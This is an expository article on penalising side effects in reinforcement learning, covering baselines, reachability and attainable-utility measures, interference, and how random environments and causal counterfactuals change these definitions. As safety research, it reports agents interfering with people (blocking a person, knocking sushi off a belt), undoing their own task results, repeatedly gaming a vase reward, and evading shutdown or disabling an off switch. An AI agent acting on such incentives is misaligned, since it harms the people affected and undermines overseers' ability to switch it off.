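# Defining side effects and interference when the environment is random

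## Side effects, baselines and interference without randomness

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a numerical reward for doing a task, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that the task did not require. The standard example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on how quickly the robot arrives, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase.

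Current systems have more ordinary side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request concerned one. To count these changes, the benchmark lists the permitted changes for each task. This is feasible for an office with three software tools, but nobody can write such a list for an open-ended environment, because it would have to cover everything the agent should leave alone.

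Researchers have therefore looked for a general rule. The usual one compares what the agent brought about with a baseline, which is what would have happened by default, and reduces the agent's reward by an amount that grows with the difference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says this is still the typical approach in the side-effects literature. The rule is easiest to make exact in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, because only one course of events could then have happened by default.

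### The penalised reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In a deterministic process, all those probabilities are 0 or 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Work on side effects usually assumes that the actions include a noop ("no operation"), which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

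Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, put the penalty into the following form. At time t the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, arrives in state sₜ₊₁, and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The baseline state s′ₜ₊₁ represents the default. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the constant β sets the weight of that number relative to the task.

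The balance between r and β, not d, separates side effects from intended effects. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of the few steps a robot saves by walking through it, while the much larger reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. A flat prohibition on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette regardless of its reward.

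The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and each choice can cause its own problems. The review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds the agent's world model as a further difficulty, because the agent has to predict the results of its actions before it can compare them with the baseline.

### Three baselines

The **starting-state baseline** compares the current state with the state in which the agent began, so s′ₜ = s₀ at every time t. It is flawed because it penalizes the agent for every change in the environment, including those the agent had no part in.

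Krakovna and colleagues built a test for this in a gridworld, a toy environment where the agent moves from square to square. The setting is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it passes through the sushi's square. Passing through that square knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains sushi, including the starting state. An agent penalized for lost possibilities therefore does better by knocking the dish off the belt so that the person can't eat it. This is interference, a departure from the default for some purpose other than the task.

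Under the **inaction baseline**, s′ₜ is the state the environment would have reached by time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. "Nothing" can mean that the agent takes the noop at every step, as Krakovna and colleagues use it, or that nobody ever switched the agent on. Either way, the person eats the sushi in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. The problem with this baseline is offsetting, where the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline, even when those effects were the point of the task.

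In the test for offsetting, a vase is on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so after a rescue the agent keeps incurring a penalty because the actual state still differs from the baseline. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

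*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the **stepwise baseline** to remove this incentive. Here s′ₜ is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken the noop in place of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off the belt in the baseline as well, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it collects the reward. The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects poorly, because an action's later consequences can become part of the baseline before they appear. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a revised version of their paper.

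It is debatable how strongly the belt vase counts against the inaction baseline. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she had become less enthusiastic about this test because its reward function was badly designed. The function rewards the agent for removing the vase but doesn't penalize it for breaking the vase afterwards. In an early version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect more reward. Flo, summarising a 2020 post by Krakovna for the *Alignment Newsletter*, says the fix is to reward the agent only in states where the task remains solved. If the agent is rewarded in every state where the vase is intact, it loses reward by breaking it, and the inaction baseline does no harm here. But the designer then has to specify the task more carefully, which a side effects penalty was supposed to make less necessary.

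### Measuring the deviation

Two of the common deviation measures rest on reachability, which is how easily an agent could get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = the maximum over policies π of E[γᵣ^N]

N is the number of steps π takes to get from x to y, γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability, and E is an average over chance. In a deterministic environment there is nothing to average over, so R(x; y) is γᵣ raised to the length of the shortest path, or 0 if there is no path. Setting γᵣ = 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is 1 if the agent can get to y and 0 if it cannot.

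**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything that makes the baseline state unreachable, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

**Relative reachability** looks at every state in the environment and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

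RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room holds two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable from the intact room. After the agent breaks the first vase, two are unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty against an intact baseline is 2/4 = 1/2. Breaking the second vase as well raises it to 3/4, whereas unreachability gives 1 in both cases. The penalty also depends on the baseline. If the second vase is already broken in the baseline and the agent has broken only the first, just one state reachable from the baseline has become unreachable, and the penalty is 1/4.

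**Attainable utility**, which comes from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions:

AU(s; s′) = (1/|ℛ|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Vᵣ(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s onwards if r were its task. Turner and colleagues wrote their version in terms of actions. For each auxiliary reward, they take the absolute difference between the value of taking action a now and the value of taking the noop now, assuming the best possible play afterwards, and then add up these differences. Comparing each action with the noop builds the stepwise baseline into the formula. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their tests five were enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the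 measure to agents that see only part of the state, by comparing averages over what the agent believes.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one reward function for each state. The main remaining difference is that relative reachability penalizes only losses in what the agent can do, while attainable utility also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that by default someone is about to switch the agent off. If the agent evades this, it can do more than it could in the baseline, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize the evasion. However, penalizing gains also discourages changes for the better.

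### Which combinations failed

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in gridworlds, using an agent that learns a table of action values by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. They averaged results over 20 random seeds and scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty and environment they picked the β with the best average performance, so a poorly chosen β cannot explain a failure.

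Besides the sushi and the belt vase, there was a third environment, Box, where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down into a corner gives the shortest path but makes it impossible to get the box out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The table lists the environments in which each combination went wrong.

| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
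|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also belt vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Belt vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Belt vase; mixed results when counting only losses | None |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi and 0.98 on the belt vase. Relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the sushi score to 0 when used with the starting-state baseline. Discounted unreachability and relative reachability lowered the belt vase score to 0 when used with the inaction baseline. In these cases, the penalty caused the bad behaviour. In the box environment, by contrast, the agent scored 0 without a penalty, and relative reachability and attainable utility fixed this with every baseline.

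The unreachability penalty passed the sushi test because it had no influence on the agent's behaviour. The belt moves on whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return to the exact starting state and the penalty is always at its maximum. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld.

Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline has no failures in the table when it counts only losses, but it failed a further test in which the agent could disable its own off switch. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline on that test. Their code assumed determinism when estimating reachability. Its method for projecting the stepwise baseline into the future also assumed determinism, and therefore did not fit the off-switch environment.

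### A formal definition of interference

The sushi restaurant is an example of interference, but not a general definition. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave one two years later in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their definition starts from a baseline policy π′, the default course of action, and assumes that the agent should depart from π′ only to complete its task. An agent with no task therefore has no good reason to depart from π′.

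To make this precise, set the task reward to 0 in every state. What is left is the no-reward process, in which the agent receives only the auxiliary reward r_aux, the term meant to discourage side effects. (A penalty is an auxiliary reward with a minus sign.) The no-reward value of a policy π is the discounted total it collects from the start state s₀:

W(π) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + …]

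There is an **interference incentive** if some policy π has W(π) > W(π′).

The definition concerns incentives, so it can apply to an auxiliary reward before any agent has interfered with anything. It also takes the baseline policy π′ as given, and Krakovna and colleagues stress that this policy does not have to be safe or good at anything. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent did not cause it, so it does not count as a side effect.

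They apply the definition to an auxiliary reward of their own, built on a simple account of why side effects matter: somebody may want to use the same environment for something else later. After the current task comes an unknown future task i, with probability F(i), and it consists in reaching a goal state gᵢ. Let Nᵢ(s) be the number of steps from s to gᵢ by the best route. In a deterministic environment the value of the future task from s is Vᵢ(s) = γ^Nᵢ(s), or 0 if gᵢ is out of reach. The future-task reward is

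r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

D(s) is the probability that the future task begins now. It is 1 if s ends the current task and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

Two states are enough to show that this reward invites interference. The agent starts in x₀. Action a moves it to x₁, where it stays for good, and action b keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always takes a. The two possible future tasks are to be in x₀ (task 0) and to be in x₁ (task 1). From x₀, task 0 is worth 1 and task 1 is worth γ, since it takes one step. From x₁, task 1 is worth 1 and task 0 is worth nothing. Neither state ends the current task, so D is 1 − γ throughout, and summing the rewards over time gives

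W(always a) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ · F(1)

W(always b) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ · (F(0) + γF(1))

Staying put beats the baseline policy exactly when F(0) + γF(1) > F(1), or equivalently F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, a 1% probability for task 0 is enough. Like the person eating the sushi, the move to x₁ happens by default and closes off an option, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to block it.

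### Removing the incentive

Krakovna and colleagues repair the reward by adding a reference agent. While the real agent works on its task and reaches state sₜ, an imagined one follows the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps and reaches s′ₜ. Both then set out for the future goal gᵢ, each by its best route, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The reward comes only when both are there. In a deterministic environment this makes the value of task i

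Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

and the auxiliary reward uses Vᵢ(sₜ, s′ₜ) in place of Vᵢ(sₜ). Being better placed than the reference agent earns nothing extra. A task that is impossible by default is worth 0 whatever the agent does, and so drops out of the calculation.

In deterministic environments, the repaired reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. For each goal, the relative reachability penalty is Vᵢ(s′) − min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)). The agent can't influence Vᵢ(s′), so subtracting this penalty ranks its options in the same order as adding the minimum.

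In the two-state example, the reference agent is always in x₁ from the first step, and task 0 is impossible there. Staying in x₀ therefore earns nothing for task 0 and only γ for task 1, while an agent that has moved to x₁ earns 1 for task 1. The value of always taking b falls to r_aux(x₀) + γβ · γF(1), which is below the baseline policy's r_aux(x₀) + γβ · F(1) whenever task 1 has nonzero probability.

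Krakovna and colleagues' experiments on a version of the sushi restaurant support this. An agent with the exact future-task reward interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the future-task values, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 with it.

In general, W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π in a deterministic environment, so no interference incentive exists. To prove this, let sₜ be the states that π visits and s′ₜ those of the baseline run, and suppose that the current task never ends, so D is always 1 − γ.

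1. By definition, W(π) is the sum over t of γᵗ(1 − γ)β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ(sₜ), Nᵢ(s′ₜ)).
2. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either one, and raising γ to a larger power gives a smaller result. Replacing the maximum with Nᵢ(s′ₜ) alone can therefore only increase the sum. The agent's own states have now disappeared from the expression.
3. **This step uses determinism.** Since max(Nᵢ(s′ₜ), Nᵢ(s′ₜ)) = Nᵢ(s′ₜ), each term γ^Nᵢ(s′ₜ) equals Vᵢ(s′ₜ, s′ₜ), which is what an agent earns for task i if it follows the baseline policy itself. The sum is therefore W(π′).

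Step 3 relies on two runs of the same policy being identical. An agent that follows π′ must be in the same state s′ₜ as the reference agent, and both must need the same number of steps to reach the goal from there. A baseline policy that picks its actions at random would break the first condition. Chance events in the environment can break both, and the agent may then have to wait for the reference agent even though it follows the baseline policy exactly.

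## How randomness breaks the deterministic definitions

Krakovna and colleagues use a vase to illustrate the difficulty. An agent's baseline policy is to stay in one spot in a room and do nothing. A person walks in and knocks the vase over 10% of the time. The agent should not save the vase when it would break by default, or break it when it would survive by default. Krakovna gave a similar example on AXRP, in which a person comes in and eats the sushi 10% of the time, and said that the definition of interference "doesn't quite work" when the environment is random.

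Suppose the penalty is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two runs, actual or baseline, and 0 otherwise. The agent can do nothing, block the person so that the vase always survives, or break the vase itself. Avoiding an interference incentive requires that the average penalty for doing nothing be no higher than for either of the other two actions. The 10% figure comes from Krakovna and colleagues, but the penalties below are calculated from the definitions and do not appear in their paper.

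### Comparing with a second run

In a deterministic environment, one run of the baseline policy is enough to find the baseline state. The obvious extension is to do the same in a random environment and let chance take its course again. This gives a **fresh-sample baseline**: one run of the baseline policy with new chance events, independent of those in the actual run. The average penalties are then

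- for doing nothing, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, because the person may knock the vase over in one run but not in the other;
- for blocking the person, 0.10, because the vase always survives in the actual run and breaks in 10% of baseline runs;
- for breaking the vase, 0.90.

The agent has a good reason not to break the vase, but it also does better by blocking the person than by doing nothing. This is an interference incentive as defined earlier, and it can be strong because a broken vase stays broken, so the penalty recurs at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty weight of β, blocking reduces the agent's total penalty by 0.08β / (1 − 0.99) = 8β. The agent will therefore block the person whenever doing so loses it less than 8β in task reward.

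The direction of the incentive depends on the odds. If the vase breaks with probability p in the baseline and with probability q under the agent's policy, the average penalty is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + q(1 − 2p)

The agent does best with q = 0, which means protecting the vase, when p is below 1/2, and with q = 1 when p is above 1/2. Suppose the person knocks the vase over 60% of the time. The penalty is then 0.48 for doing nothing and 0.40 for breaking the vase, so the agent does better by breaking it. At 50%, every policy gets a penalty of 0.5, so the penalty doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

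Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, removes the incentive to break the vase but not the incentive to block the person. The agent is now penalized only if its own vase is broken and the baseline vase is intact, which happens with probability q(1 − p). This probability is 0.09 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it blocks the person. Blocking has the lower expected penalty even if the vase breaks by default 99% of the time. The incentive disappears only at p = 1, when the breakage is certain and the environment is deterministic again.

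The average distance between independent draws from two distributions is called the Łukaszyk–Karmowski distance. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this distance can be positive even when the two distributions are the same. *MICo* (2021) uses it to measure how similar two states are for a reinforcement learning agent. Under a given policy, a state's distance from itself is zero only if everything that follows from it is deterministic, and the distance reflects how spread out the outcomes are. An agent that follows the baseline policy is therefore penalized for the randomness of its environment, and it can reduce the penalty by making the outcome more certain.

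*MICo* also includes a correction that subtracts half of each distribution's distance to itself. In the vase example this leaves a penalty of (p − q)², which is 0 for doing nothing, 0.01 for blocking and 0.81 for breaking the vase, so doing nothing is again the best policy. But the penalty now compares how often the vase breaks under each policy rather than comparing individual runs. In *MICo*'s own setting, the correction also removes the guarantee that the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference in their values. In one example the values differ by 1.8 and the corrected distance is only 1.29.

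Fresh samples are easy to introduce by accident. The algorithm in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper draws the reference agent's next state separately from the real agent's. In their experiments, they estimated the baseline from what had happened when the agent took a noop in the past. This worked about as well as an exact model, but in those gridworlds a noop in a given state always has the same result. In a random environment, a remembered noop is a fresh sample. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020), Krakovna also suggested drawing a single baseline state from a run of doing nothing, so that the penalty would not depend on how many steps had passed since the start. In a random environment, this too gives a fresh sample.

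### Where the proof fails

The future-task reward has the same fault. Take a future task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it, and suppose it takes n steps whenever the vase is intact. Both the agent and the reference agent have to reach the goal, so both need an intact vase. The task is then worth, on average,

- 0.9 × 0.9 × γⁿ = 0.81γⁿ if the agent does nothing;
- 1 × 0.9 × γⁿ = 0.90γⁿ if it blocks the person.

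The agent cannot change the 10% chance that the reference agent's vase is broken. It can only make sure that its own vase is intact, and it receives reward for doing so.

Tasks that need a broken vase, such as sweeping up the pieces, weaken the incentive to block the person, but only slightly, because an agent with an intact vase can always break it. If breaking it takes one extra step, doing nothing saves that step only when the vase breaks in both runs, which has a probability of 0.01. The advantage is 0.01 × (1 − γ), or 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, before discounting for the rest of the route. The incentive to block the person remains unless tasks that need a broken vase are hundreds of times more likely than tasks that need an intact one.

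The ceiling that the deterministic proof put on what any policy can earn survives, because it holds in every single run and therefore on average:

E[γ^max(Nᵢ(sₜ), Nᵢ(s′ₜ))] ≤ E[γ^Nᵢ(s′ₜ)]

For the flower task, the right-hand side is 0.90γⁿ. The proof also needed an agent that follows the baseline policy to reach this ceiling, and with a fresh sample it does not. The two distances, N for the agent and N′ for the reference agent, are now independent draws from the same distribution. Whenever the agent is the unluckier of the two, max(N, N′) is larger than N′. Therefore

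E[γ^max(N, N′)] < E[γ^N′]

unless the distance is the same in every run. For the flower task the left-hand side is 0.81γⁿ. Doing nothing falls short of the ceiling, and blocking the person reaches it. Krakovna and colleagues' tentative repair, which is to condition on the random seed, would make the two distances equal again.

In this example, the random event happens before the future task begins, but randomness on the way to the goal also causes a problem. Suppose the agent and the reference agent are in the same state, and the best route to the goal takes either 1 step or 5, with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, an agent on its own would earn (0.9 + 0.9⁵)/2 ≈ 0.75 on average. With two independent agents, both arrive after one step only a quarter of the time, and the average drops to 0.9/4 + 3 × 0.9⁵/4 ≈ 0.67. Relative reachability avoids this second problem because it averages over the possible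 routes before it compares the two states, so the penalty between a state and itself is always 0. The two methods are therefore not equivalent here, as they are in deterministic environments.

### Comparing with an average

Comparing the actual vase with the average of many baseline runs avoids the noise that a single second run adds, but it penalizes doing nothing more than blocking the person. If an intact vase counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the baseline average is 0.9, so an intact vase is 0.1 away from it and a broken one is 0.9 away. The average penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for doing nothing and 0.10 for blocking the person.

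These numbers are the same as before because, when an outcome can only be 0 or 1, its distance from the average baseline equals its average distance from the individual baseline runs. Counting only losses again gives 0.09 for doing nothing and 0 for blocking. Squaring the distance increases the ratio, giving 0.09 for doing nothing and 0.01 for blocking.

The mismatch arises because the baseline is an average over possible outcomes, while each run has only one. If a vase has a 90% chance of surviving, the baseline treats it as nine-tenths intact, but in any run it is either intact or broken. An agent that follows the baseline policy is therefore penalized in every run, and most heavily when the less likely outcome occurs. Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that the comparison should be with "a specific counterfactual as opposed to an average over counterfactuals", but had found no satisfactory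 way to do this outside a simulator.

### Starting states and reachability

The starting-state baseline does not need a second run, but it also fails in the vase example. The vase is intact at the start, so doing nothing receives an average penalty of 0.10, while blocking the person receives no penalty.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) shows how this affects trained agents. Its environment follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. Some levels contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. In one task, the agent has to remove red cells. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners, the penalty worked roughly as intended. At λ = 1.0, it reduced the damage to green patterns, which are unrelated to the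 task, from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum, and the agent still completed 0.70 of the task, down from 0.76. The table gives the results with spawners, which produce the yellow cells.

| Penalty λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

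An agent that never touches a yellow cell still scores about 0.1 for disruption, because the benchmark compares samples from two random runs. The 0.09 in the top row therefore means no interference. At λ = 0.5, disruption is ten times as high. Every new yellow cell is a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroys the new growth to restore that state. At λ = 1.5, it achieves almost nothing. The effect is weaker when the task is to build patterns. Yellow disruption stays at 0.09 to 0.10 up to λ = 1.0 and rises to 0.27 only at λ = 1.5, where the agent completes only 3% of its task.

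Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with a similar penalty in SafeLife. The agents caused few side effects in the levels without spawners, but in the level with spawners they wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

Randomness also causes problems for penalties based on reachability, because it changes what reachability means. Krakovna and colleagues show that undiscounted reachability, which is either 0 or 1 in a deterministic environment, becomes the probability of ever reaching the state under the best policy. In planning research, *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) uses a related distinction between weak reversibility, which roughly means that an action can be undone with luck, and strong reversibility, which roughly means that it is certain to be undoable. It suggests that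 an agent could consult a human before taking an action that is only weakly reversible.

Random events can also make states unreachable even if the agent does nothing. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of some irreversible event, the probability that the starting state is still reachable is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 after 1,000 steps, and below 1% after 5,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which deals with agents that learn without environment resets, makes the general point that such an agent eventually loses its starting states permanently unless it can avoid these hazards completely. A penalty for losing the starting state gives the agent a reason to suppress the hazards, as in the sushi example.

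Even without irreversible events, a random environment rarely returns to exactly the same state. Wainwright and Eckersley note that nearly all the states an agent visits in such an environment are unique, which makes reachability hard to use. For example, if the room with the vase also had 20 lamps, each randomly on or off at every step, the lamps would have 2²⁰ configurations, a little over a million. The agent would have to wait about a million steps for a particular one to come up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of any particular configuration is about 0.0001. The unreachability penalty is then about 0.9999 while the vase is intact and 1 after it breaks, so the irrelevant lamps account for almost all of the penalty. Undiscounted reachability avoids this problem because every configuration comes up eventually, but it ignores how long the agent would have to wait. *Challenges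 for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that chaotic dynamics cause a similar problem without any randomness.

Randomness also makes reachability harder to learn from experience. In Krakovna and colleagues' implementation, the agent begins by assuming that no state can be reached from any other, and adds a route each time it observes a transition. If it never sees the same state twice, it never observes a route back to an earlier state. It also records a route as reliable after seeing the transition once, even if that transition has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening.

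A coarser description of the state would solve the problem of the lamps. Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. Such a description could leave out the lamps but would have to include the vase, so the agent would still have a reason to block the person.

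## Interventional and counterfactual baselines in a causal model

A fresh-sample baseline penalizes an agent that does nothing, because the person may knock the vase over in one run and miss it in the other. This can be avoided by comparing the whole distribution of outcomes under the agent's policy with the distribution under the baseline policy, or by comparing single outcomes from two runs with the same chance events. The transition probabilities of a Markov decision process are enough to compare distributions, but not to compare runs with the same chance events, because a 10% chance of breaking doesn't identify anything that could be held fixed across two runs. A structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents the chance events as variables that can be given the same values in both runs.

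### Variables, functions and noise

In a structural causal model, every variable Xᵢ gets its value from a function:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here paᵢ (short for "parents") stands for the variables that directly cause Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is an unobserved noise term. The noise terms are random and independent of one another. The functions are deterministic, so the values of the noise terms determine the values of all the other variables.

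The vase needs two variables, the agent's action A and the state of the vase V, and one noise term U. Let U be 1 if the person is on course to hit the vase, which has a probability of 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The function for V is then:

- if the agent does nothing, the vase breaks when U = 1 and survives when U = 0;
- if the agent blocks the person, the vase survives for both values of U;
- if the agent breaks the vase, it is broken for both values of U.

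The 10% now belongs to U alone. The agent can change what follows from U, but not U itself.

Pearl's do-operator represents an action imposed from outside. The expression do(A = nothing) replaces whatever normally determines A with the fixed value "nothing" and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. The result can differ from what happened in past cases where the agent did nothing. Suppose the vase would break on 10% of visits if the agent always did nothing. An operator watches the door, foresees eight out of ten of these accidents, and makes the agent block the person in exactly those cases. In 100 visits, the agent does nothing about 92 times, and the vase breaks in about 2 of them. The logged breakage rate when the agent does nothing is therefore about 2.2%, while the rate under do(A = nothing) is 10%.

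Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association**, written P(y | x), is about what an observation indicates. How often does the vase break on visits when the agent happens to do nothing?
- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)), is about the result of an action. How often would the vase break if the agent always did nothing?
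- **Counterfactuals**, written P(yₓ | x′, y′), are about what would have happened if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. The agent blocked the person and the vase survived. Would it have broken if the agent had done nothing?

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not those above. Experiments can answer questions about interventions, but not about counterfactuals. As Pearl points out, nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have done without the drug. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places at the level of intervention multi-armed bandits, in which an agent learns by trial and error which of several actions gives the highest reward.

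*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes interventional from counterfactual questions in a way that is useful for baselines. A question is interventional if the separate distributions of outcomes under each action are enough to answer it. It is counterfactual if the answer also depends on the joint distribution of those outcomes, for example on whether the vase would break on the same visits under one action as under another.

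### A decision process with explicit noise

A Markov decision process fits this framework if each step has its own noise term uₜ:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that this is always possible, even if the agent sees only part of the state. The variable uₜ is uniform between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into segments, one for each possible next state, with lengths equal to the states' probabilities. The next state is the one whose segment contains uₜ. If the agent does nothing, for example, the segment for a broken vase could run from 0 to 0.1. Reordering the segments doesn't change the probabilities, but it can change the counterfactuals.

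A stochastic policy has its own noise term wₜ, so its actions are aₜ = π(sₜ, wₜ). Switching from the agent's policy π to the baseline policy π′ is an intervention that replaces the function for every action but leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged.

Let u be all the noise terms of a run, and let sₜ(π, u) be the state that π reaches at time t with that noise. For a fixed u, there is only one such state. A random environment is therefore a probability distribution over deterministic environments, and in each of these, "what would have happened" has a single answer, as it did in the sushi and belt vase examples.

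### The three steps of a counterfactual

Usually nobody observes u directly. Someone who wants to know what the baseline policy would have led to has to work backwards from the record. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give Pearl's names for the steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the noise from what happened, by replacing its original distribution with its distribution given the observations.
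2. **Action.** Replace the agent's policy with the baseline policy.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute the outcome using the inferred noise.

Suppose the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. This can only happen if U = 1. If the baseline policy is also to do nothing, recomputing the outcome with U = 1 gives a broken vase again, so the agent has not departed from the baseline. We can also use U = 1 to work out that the vase would certainly have survived if the agent had blocked the person.

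Now suppose the agent blocks the person and the vase survives. It would have survived for either value of U, so abduction leaves the probability that U = 1 at 0.1. The probability that the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing is therefore also 0.1. Within the model, U has a definite value that determines whether the vase would have broken, but we can't infer that value from the record.

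A more detailed record can help estimate whether the vase would have broken. Suppose a person on course for the vase bumps into the blocking agent 90% of the time, while anyone else does so 10% of the time. The probability that a person is on course and bumps the agent is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that a person is not on course and bumps it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A recorded bump therefore raises the chance that the vase would have broken to 50%. If the record shows no bump, the chance falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%.

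Over many steps, the record of the actual run can become irrelevant to the counterfactual one. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, study a common type of noise model in which this happens whenever the two runs have no possible next state in common. The actual outcome of that step then gives no information about the counterfactual step, whose probabilities are just the ordinary transition probabilities. In their example, if an imagined treatment takes a patient into very different states from the real treatment, the prediction is no longer specific to that patient.

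The three steps can also be drawn as a single model, called a twin network. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (a 1994 paper posted online in 2013), describe it. One copies all the variables and functions but keeps a single set of noise terms, which feeds both copies. An asterisk marks the variables of the counterfactual world:

```
actual world            A  = block    --->   V  = intact

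^

|
shared noise                                 U

|

v
counterfactual world    A* = nothing  --->   V* = ?
```

Conditioning on the observations in the upper half gives the probability distribution of V* in the lower half, which is the same answer the three steps produce. According to *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), the advantage is that a twin network avoids a separate abduction step, which can take a lot of computation, and needs only ordinary probabilistic inference on a larger model. For a decision process, the network has two chains of states, and the noise uₜ feeds into step t of both. If the lower chain had its own noise instead, it would be a fresh-sample baseline.

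### Three penalties

Let d be a deviation measure that is never negative and is 0 when the two states are identical. Relative reachability and attainable utility both qualify. Write P(π) for the distribution of the state at time t under policy π. There are then three ways to penalize π for departing from π′:

- the **interventional penalty**, Δ_int(π) = W(P(π), P(π′)), where W is a distance between distributions;
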